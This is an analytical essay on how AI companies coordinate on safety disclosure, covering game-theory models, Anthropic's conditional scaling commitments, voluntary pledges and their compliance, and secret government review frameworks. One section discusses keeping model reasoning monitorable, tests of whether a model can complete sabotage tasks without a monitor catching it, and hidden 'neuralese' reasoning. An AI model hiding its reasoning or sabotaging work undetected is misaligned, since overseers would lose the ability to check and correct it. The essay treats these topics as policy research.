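Askell and colleagues replace the numbers in these tables with letters and identify five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate: high confidence that the other company will cooperate, a large gain if both cooperate, a small loss if it cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting the other, and a large loss if neither cooperates. They note that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because every change that solves the dilemma would also solve the hunt, but some changes that solve the hunt would not solve the dilemma.

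They leave open which game AI companies are playing, whether competition will create such a problem, and how bad it would be. They deliberately analyze the more pessimistic cases, in which the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that in many markets, later entrants do better because they can learn from the leader. They expect the problem to be worse when the leading companies are closely matched.

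Companies also face the choice again with each new model, which can make the first table more like the second. Suppose that A and B both disclose, but each will stay silent forever if the other is ever silent. A company that goes silent gets 4 once and then 1 at every later release, instead of 3 each time. With the numbers in the first table, neither company gains by going silent if it gives each release at least a third as much weight as the one before. The drawback is that companies would punish silence with more silence, so the public would lose both reports if either company stopped disclosing.

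The threat also fails if a company thinks the next model will decide who wins the race. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make development more like a game played once, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

Another difficulty is that companies rarely choose between full disclosure and total silence. Askell and colleagues admit that their model leaves this out, and that companies may not know whether a rival is keeping an agreement. A developer can publish a safety report of hundreds of pages that omits the most important result, and its rival may not notice or may have no clear rule to cite. A detailed common standard, such as STREAM, would help even without penalties, because both companies would know what counts as disclosing.

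Askell and colleagues suggest that companies open up gradually. Each would disclose a little, check that the others had done the same, and then disclose more, so that none would risk much at any step. They also think openness can build the trust that other kinds of cooperation require, including joint safeguards.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their safety promises depend on what their competitors do. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Anthropic cited a collective action problem to explain why version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, differed from the previous version.

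Anthropic had previously committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the July edition of the policy, Anthropic argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

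The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ greatly. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even well-funded groups wouldn't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using it. On its own, Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share policy recommendations with officials. GovAI notes that Anthropic had presented some of the industry recommendations as its own commitments in the old policy.

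An appendix lists three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
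- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it can.
- If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The second commitment does not apply if even one competitor is careless or discloses too little for Anthropic to judge. Anthropic could then go ahead, partly because its models add little to a danger that others have already created. It would have to acknowledge the absolute risk and report what it had done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning played a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the risk report. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

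One would expect these promises from a company in the second table, which cooperates if it believes that others will. But a company in the first table could make the same promises, because it wouldn't have to do anything until its rivals had acted and it had decided for itself that the evidence was strong enough. The policy is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic believes about acting alone than of what it would do if its rivals cooperated.

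It also bears more on safeguards than on disclosure. Anthropic made its reporting duties, including its regular risk reports, unconditional, so by its own account it can disclose a good deal alone, and the harder problem is maintaining strong safeguards when rivals don't.

Disclosure still matters to that harder problem, because Anthropic can't match rivals' safeguards without good evidence of what they are. The policy states that such commitments may help prevent a race to the bottom if other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" that they prioritize safety. A common reporting rule could provide those demonstrations. Joint rules might also make safeguards cheaper, as Anthropic suggests that developers under credible common rules wouldn't need to protect their models from theft by one another.

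A strict promise by one company can even make its disclosures less reliable. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, argued that the old policy had distorted Anthropic's risk assessments. If staff had concluded that a model crossed certain thresholds, the policy could have required a pause that hurt the company badly and did the public little good. Such a policy gives staff a reason to conclude from doubtful evidence that a model is below the thresholds. If a rule imposed the same pause on every developer, an honest assessment would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage, although staff would still have some reason to avoid a pause.

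### The effort to agree on monitorability

Researchers at several companies have tried to reach an agreement on monitorability. The 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability had more than 40 authors from competing companies, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sound alarm*. A company that gave up a powerful but less readable design would put only itself at a disadvantage if its rivals adopted it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he wants to prevent a race to adopt such designs.

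On October 8, 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published a letter to the company's safety committees and an advisory council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, made three recommendations:

- OpenAI should keep its September commitment to host outside safety auditors, including Altman's promise of employee-like access, and shouldn't use the dismissals as a pretext for retreating from it.
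- It should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. As long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, neither OpenAI nor other frontier developers should go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
- It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

On the second point, the three wrote that "industry-wide coordination on this issue is important" and hoped OpenAI would support employees who worked on it. They did not ask for a law, penalties or a common standard for disclosing safety evaluations. Wang had separately signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, but the letter did not include that request.

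According to the letter, Mikita Balesni was leading work on commitments by several companies to prevent a loss of monitorability. He wrote that he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives, understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three described the work as an attempt to set "cross-company limits" on developing designs that overseers can't monitor. The letter doesn't name the other companies or give any terms.

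OpenAI gave a different account of the dismissals, saying an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its statement of October 9, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" but doesn't describe it. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

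The researchers disputed this. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Tomek Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him only that it objected to how he communicated with METR, and had given him no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni gave a similar account and, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports, denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, Jasmine Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access that IT had failed to remove, and reported it within minutes. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what else OpenAI found.

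Both sides agreed that joint action was needed. OpenAI wrote in its statement that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This is evidence that the company saw a limit to what it could do alone, but as thezvi pointed out, OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's proposals whether or not it meant it. The dispute also exposes a practical obstacle to joint action. Companies can't negotiate common limits unless their employees talk to outsiders about unreleased work, and employees may avoid such conversations if they don't know which ones could get them fired.

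### Limits or disclosure alone

An agreement on monitorability could restrict what companies build or only require them to report it. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, an online discussion, covers both options. "Neuralese" is reasoning that a model does in internal numbers instead of readable text. The discussion opens with a proposal that companies agree to use a model internally only if it can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. They could meet this test in any way they liked, for example by keeping the reasoning readable or finding better ways to study the model's internal workings.

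One participant replied that companies would dispute the results. By the time a model failed the test, staff would have spent months on it and the company would badly want to use it. The company would argue about whether the testers had pushed the model too hard, or whether a small fix was enough. The participant preferred a ban on certain designs, which would apply before companies spent money on them.

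The same participant also suggested a version with no pass mark. Companies would commit to disclosing how monitorable their internal models are, and a third party might check their methods and the unredacted results. Companies would have less reason to manipulate tests they didn't have to pass, and they could include experimental tests that are too unreliable to decide whether a model goes ahead. The weakness is that a company could disclose a terrible result and still go ahead with the model.

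Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. Its paper *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to estimate how many steps of reasoning a model can do in sequence without writing anything down. A company could publish this estimate without revealing the whole design, which should make disclosure easier.

A ban on powerful designs looks more like the first table, because a company that broke it could gain a large advantage. Disclosure alone may look more like the second, because a company gives up much less by reporting a number than by abandoning a design. Companies might therefore agree to disclosure more easily, and the reports would help them decide whether they could trust one another to keep to stricter limits.

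### Companies that already disclose on their own

The claim that companies lose a lot by disclosing alone does not easily explain why some of them disclose so much. OpenAI reported the fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability without waiting for its rivals to publish similar results. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and lets METR publish criticism without approval. Both companies may benefit, because being open about bad news makes their good news more believable and may attract employees and customers who care about safety.

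Disclosure can also spread by competition, as Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators suggests. If one company's public commitment puts pressure on the next, one company going first may be enough to get them out of the bad outcome in the second table without a formal agreement.

This is a serious objection to the claim that no company will disclose alone, but not to the economic theory, which predicts that some will. With a cost of 0.2, 60% of companies still publish. The problem is that the other 40% do not, and that even the more open companies choose item by item what to disclose. If readers had punished the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in all three reports they graded, the company with the best answers would have had a good reason to fill them.

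Competition can also reward companies more for promising disclosure than for disclosing. OpenAI's November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge, and a company that gets most of the credit for a fraction of the openness it promised has a strong reason not to disclose more. Customers are unlikely to compare redaction clauses, so common definitions would help even companies that already intend to be open.

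The first company to adopt a practice earns trust for itself and also shows regulators that the practice is affordable, which makes it harder for rivals to claim otherwise. Anthropic hopes to advance its industry recommendations partly by setting an example. California now requires large developers to publish the kind of framework that Anthropic first published voluntarily.

How much a company needs its rivals to disclose too probably depends on the information. The number of questions in a test, the uncertainty in a score and an existing human baseline are easy to publish and of little use to a competitor, so a company has no good reason to wait for the others. Details of a new design, or of how heavily a company relies on its own models for research, could help a rival a great deal. A company might reasonably refuse to publish these without at least some assurance that its rivals would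 do the same, and perhaps the threat of a penalty if they didn't.

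## The argument that the agreement itself must be public

Companies could give one another that assurance in a private agreement. The case for publishing the agreement is that a promise is more believable when breaking it has consequences. A company faces those consequences only if somebody notices, and outsiders can notice only if they know the terms. If each company will disclose only when it expects its rivals to, each must also know that the same terms apply to all of them, and that the others know this too.

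Readers know that OpenAI gave SecureBio less time than agreed to test GPT-6 Astra because SecureBio disclosed both the agreed time and the time it got. If it had disclosed only the time it got, readers might have thought the test was rushed, but they couldn't have known that OpenAI had agreed to more. Altman's pledge of employee-like access was also public, so critics could compare it with what OpenAI later signed.

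### What the companies must know about one another

Suppose an official visits two developers, A and B, separately, and each signs a promise to publish its failed safety tests. As in a stag hunt, each will keep its promise only if it expects the other to do the same. The official later tells each in confidence that the other has signed.

Both companies now know that both have signed. But A doesn't know that B has heard about A's signature. A may suspect that B thinks it is the only company to have signed and will stay silent. A would then be the only one publishing its failures, so it stays silent too. B can reason the same way, and neither publishes.

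If A and B had signed in the same room, each would have seen the other sign and known that the other was watching. The signatures would then be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about them, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. A large enough penalty would also solve the problem.

Publishing an agreement is an easy way to create common knowledge, but the two companies could also have created it by signing in private. The example therefore shows only that the signatories must know about one another. The case for telling everyone else depends on whether outsiders also need to rely on the promise or help enforce it. They might include customers, legislators, employees who could report a breach, and smaller companies deciding whether to join.

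### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) examines how outsiders can hold AI developers to their commitments. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true, even if they can't establish it with certainty.

Brundage and colleagues think claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the limited information that is public. Some of their examples would be much easier to check than others. An auditor with the right records could find out whether a company had kept a promise to follow data-handling rules it had already specified, but people would disagree about what counted as breaking a promise to act in line with society's interests.

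Publishing an agreement lets people see whether its terms are vague, but not what the developers have done. Suppose several developers publish a promise to give a government institute every new model at least 20 working days before release. Readers would know what counts as a breach, but to detect one they would also need to know when the institute received each model and whether it was the version the developer released.

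Most of the measures that Brundage and colleagues recommend would help supply such evidence, including outside audits, records of how a company built and tested a system, shared incident reports, and precise measurements of computing power. But these measures would not be enough, because some important claims can't be verified, and governments and standards bodies would still have to give developers reasons to act in the public interest.

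Brundage and colleagues compare the problem to arms control, where no outside authority can force a state to comply. States mostly rely on the threat that others will respond in kind. A state that can't see what its rivals are doing may assume they are cheating and start cheating too. Agreements are more likely to work when there is a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, when a weapon seems more horrible than useful, when states can check one another's compliance, and when few states have to take part.

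A public text can help set a clear limit, but it doesn't provide inspections. States also don't always need a text. Brundage and colleagues mention neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons that create debris as cases where states have shown mutual restraint without a formal agreement.

### The 2023 understanding on testing before release

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain's prime minister announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's privileged access to their models. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), described the testing agreement as a plan to test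 models both before and after deployment.

The published statement from the session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), was much weaker. In it, the leaders of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. They acknowledged that developers are responsible for safety testing and that governments have a role in ensuring that outside evaluations happen. The statement contains no promise by any company to submit a model to a government.

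Early interpretations of the announcement differed. UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, wrote that government officials would examine the companies' models and referred to "signatories". It named nine companies that had agreed but omitted xAI, which the official statement includes.

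The following spring, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, relayed in its newsletter a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The center took this as a strong sign that companies shouldn't be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests.

Readers of the newsletter asked where the commitment was. One of its writers answered that the companies had very likely made some kind of commitment, but that nobody had published the details, which might never have been clear. Another commenter suspected that the summit statement was the whole agreement. The writer accepted that this was possible, and that in that case the companies had not violated the agreement. The writer then revised the newsletter's opening to describe the evidence more clearly.

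This episode only partly supports the case for publication. If the companies made a spoken promise, nobody could prove that they broke it, because no text had been published. But if the statement was the whole agreement, its terms were public from the first day, and the confusion arose because officials overstated it. The companies could have cleared this up by explaining what they had agreed to, but apparently none did.

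The statement, the speech and the press release are still public, and no fuller text seems to have appeared. Companies' cooperation with the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is still voluntary. According to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, TIME confirmed in 2025 that even Google DeepMind had not given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before deploying it.

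In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The Greek outlet Enikos relays this Politico story in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, although the institute had been able to test GPT-6 Astra before release. Britain could not have called Anthropic's decision a breach of the 2023 statement.

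### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel through which AI companies warn one another about dangers. All its member firms signed the agreement behind it in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that they can share:

- Flaws in models, such as ways to get past their safeguards.
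- Threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or tamper with it.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Sharing is voluntary and limited to members. The Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope and set up legal protections.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum did not disclose how many items they shared or which companies contributed. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside the Forum, and to develop tools too sensitive to publish. In June, its director, Meserole (2026), told American lawmakers about both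 this private channel and the material the Forum publishes on its website.

The Forum has published the agreement's general subject matter but not its text. Outsiders can't tell how quickly members are supposed to report a problem, whether they can keep quiet about their most advanced models, or what happens to a company that learns from others without contributing. Since sharing is voluntary, the agreement may contain very little that a member could breach.

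This secrecy is easier to defend than the uncertainty about the 2023 promise, because the members are the main parties relying on the agreement and they know who has signed it. They can presumably also notice if a company never contributes. Publication matters more if companies cite the agreement to persuade legislators or the public that the industry is managing its risks, because outsiders have only the Forum's word that the sharing works.

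### The White House review of new models

An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed American officials to design a voluntary system for reviewing powerful AI models before release. The order itself is public. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. A classified process determines which models qualify, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* quotes a clause that subjects this access to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

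The detailed framework is not public. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through it on August 4 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

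Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed on the meetings. The framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks, but it did not clearly define either condition. It excluded open models, which anyone can download. During a review, a company would limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment, and log who used it. It was unclear who the "trusted partners" that would get early access were.

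Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, then sued to enforce the request, as described in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The first response ran to 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything useful, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

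On October 30, the government refused to release any of another 30 records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. One record was a seven-page document dated July 31, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the exemptions the government claimed for this document, which protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged government communications.

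The public therefore has the order, the framework's title, date and length, and some anonymous accounts of its contents. That is too little to recognise a breach. The quoted wording about access sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so if a company handed over a model two days before release, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had broken the terms.

The secrecy can also discourage companies from taking part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they argued secrecy helped the biggest developers, since officials had largely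 left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview.

The companies at the briefings learned something about the terms their rivals would face, but because the framework is voluntary, they can't tell from the terms which rivals have accepted them. Outsiders also can't check later claims about the policy. For example, when the White House asked companies to hold models back from Britain's institute, a senior official called this American policy for every new frontier model, but nobody outside can look up whether the framework contains such a rule.

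### The case for private agreements

Private channels let companies speak more freely. A company that has just found a way around its own safeguards may warn its rivals within hours if it trusts them to keep quiet. If the warning might become public, its lawyers will want to review it first, and the company may wait until it has a fix. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants developers to be able to brief governments informally on new capabilities and preliminary findings from internal tests. A company would be less willing to share an uncertain result if it expected the press to report it.

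The information can also be dangerous. A collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, as would a list of the hacking skills a government cannot detect. If a precise threshold were public, a developer might adjust a model to score just below it. Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, argues that early access to models could give the American government a valuable head start in offensive and defensive hacking. The column accepts that keeping the whole process secret doesn't inspire confidence, but suggests that the science is too young to have produced much of a safety test to reveal.

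Private agreements may also be easier to reach. Companies can change a clause that doesn't work without anyone accusing them of retreating from a promise. A company that wouldn't publicly admit weaknesses in its safeguards might agree to discuss them with five others. If publication would keep the most important companies from signing, a private agreement could do more for safety than a public one that only a few accept.

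The objection I find hardest to answer is that making an agreement public can weaken its terms. Companies and governments know that critics will quote a public text against them, so they may agree only to terms too vague to break. The statement that leaders published at Bletchley contained no specific duty to test anything. A private document could have named the models, the number of days and the people responsible.

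But a secret agreement can also be vague. If the accounts given to Axios are right, officials kept the White House framework secret and still didn't clearly define which models it covered. A vague private agreement has most of the drawbacks of a vague public one, and outsiders can't point out the vagueness.

### Publishing the terms but not the information

One reply to these objections is that companies and governments can publish the terms of an agreement while keeping the information they exchange private. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could publish a rule requiring each member to warn the others within three days of confirming a serious flaw in its biological safeguards. Attackers could read the rule without learning about any flaw.

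American export controls have worked this way for decades. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government published limits on encryption strength and computer performance, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, but kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests that officials could likewise publish the computing power or capabilities that trigger a review of an AI model and keep the tests secret.

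Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* also argues for narrow restrictions. It accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but argues that they have no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the general criteria for judging one.

This reply answers most of the worry about dangerous information, because knowing who has joined an agreement, which events they must report, how soon, and to whom would rarely help an attacker. Companies can also remain candid, as long as they can trust the limits on what becomes public.

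The comparison with encryption works less well for thresholds. The length of an encryption key is a simple number, but a model's hacking score depends on which tests are used and how testers elicit the ability. Computing power is easier to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers could use a public threshold based on computing power to know when to contact the government, and officials could then use secret tests to decide whether a model needed a full review.

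Outsiders also can't tell from the public terms alone whether members are complying. Under the three-day rule, a year without any published warnings could mean that the members found no serious flaws, reported them all privately, or ignored the rule. An auditor with access to the private records could publish how many warnings the members sent and how many were late. With so few members, even those figures might reveal too much about one company, so the auditor might sometimes have to publish only whether the members had followed the rule.

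The worry about vague drafting remains, because it concerns the terms themselves. Negotiating in private and publishing the result would help, since companies could make concessions without defending every draft. The terms Apollo Research disclosed for its work at OpenAI are fairly specific, but two organisations with a shared project can agree on details more easily than ten companies and eleven governments. Even after a large group publishes its terms, key words may remain open to dispute. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that critics of Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro had to ask the company to define "deployment" as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

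## How public promises have been kept, with and without penalties

AI companies have made governments several public promises that outsiders can at least partly check. These promises carried no penalty when the companies made them. The largest developers have since done much of what they promised, while smaller signatories have done less. Some of the largest developers have also weakened their promises as their models became more capable.

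### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight promises included having insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reporting publicly on what their models could do and how safe they were. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

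In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect threats from insiders. They scored each company using only what it had published itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24 and Google with 23, while Apple got four.

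The six Frontier Model Forum members took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also scored much higher than the eight that joined in September. Since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better.

Public reporting is the only one of the eight promises that committed the companies to publishing anything, so it is the fairest test of whether they disclosed what they said they would. Their average score on it was 64%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, so companies would probably do that even without a promise to the White House.

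For the other promises, a low score may only mean that a company kept quiet. The average for protecting model weights was 23%, but a company with excellent security might not want to describe it to thieves. Still, at least one company met each of the three requirements for this promise with public evidence, so the others could probably have said more. (The published figures for this promise don't agree. The abstract gives an average of 17% and counts Palantir among the companies with nothing, while the tables give Palantir full marks, which accounts for the whole difference.)

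Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either, and most of that half passed automatically. The eight companies to which the promise applied averaged 84%.

Vague wording caused much of the trouble. Companies promised, for example, to empower "trust and safety teams" and to protect children. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. Two people who said yes at random half the time would agree on about 50%. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against the promise. Meta therefore got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents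 the detection of some abuse.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that didn't sign. OpenAI and Anthropic might have published the same reports anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining what they did about each one and whether they would have done it regardless. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its commitments next to its actions, but they don't treat it as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments.

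### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy AI systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by then, and the final number was 20.

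The companies agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, but they could withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also agreed to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing the risks of their models, "if at all". Each company decides for itself whether the harm to its business is disproportionate, and a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

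The promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that 12 of the 20 companies had published one and named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed but appear on neither list. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). So at least six companies broke a clear public promise, and no penalty followed. When the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in May 2024, he said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor.

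Stelling and her co-authors, from the nonprofit SaferAI, then graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The table gives the scores from a revised version of their assessment. The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the best provision among the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best company | All the best provisions combined |
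|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The low scores partly reflect the choice of standard, because nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. But companies also fell far short of one another's best provisions, which is more damning. The median company could have tripled its score by copying those provisions, much as the companies in the STREAM comparison could have improved their model reports. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk.

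Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Most companies used the weaker kind of language for important decisions such as pausing development. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept. If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without saying what that means, nobody can show that it broke the promise. This supports the worry that companies will make public promises vague, although the frameworks don't show whether private promises would have been more precise.

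Companies can also change a framework before anyone catches them breaking it. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. Revising a framework can be sensible, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision strengthens or weakens the framework unless the company lists its changes and explains them.

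The assessment covers only what the frameworks contain, so a detailed framework will score well even if the company ignores it, and a company that manages risk well but writes little about it will score badly. The graders also disclose a possible conflict of interest, because SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

### Reports that came late or not at all

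Release dates provide firmer evidence than scores, because readers can check whether a report had been published when the model came out. Three cases from 2025 drew particular criticism.

- Gemini 2.5 Pro: Google made the model available on March 25 and published a short model card on April 16. In the meantime, it told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available.
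- GPT-4.1: OpenAI released the model on April 14 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model".
- Grok 4: xAI released the model on July 9 without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish a model card until August 20.

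OpenAI had the best excuse of the three. The White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already available, and OpenAI already had more capable models than GPT-4.1. Google's explanation was weaker. Google had introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, and its users faced the same risks whether or not the company called the release experimental.

When 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its word that August, the company told TIME it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. This claim is difficult to disprove because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting on an individual model. A rule requiring a report on the day a model first became available to the public would have settled the matter. California has since adopted a very similar rule for the largest developers.

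These cases don't show how often reports are late. Critics noticed them because the companies are famous and had published reports for earlier models. A company that never publishes a report may attract less attention.

### What the indices measure

Two recurring indices track how open companies are, and both recently reported a decline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from a model's training data to its economic effects. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

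Much of this fall could come from changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. Every company in the 2024 index had submitted a report on itself, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information on six of the 13 companies themselves. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also advises caution in interpreting the drop.

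The addition of new companies can't explain why scores fell for those already in the index. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google six and Anthropic five. The harder indicators might account for the smaller losses. The clearest evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped publishing information they used to disclose. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though its score was well above average.

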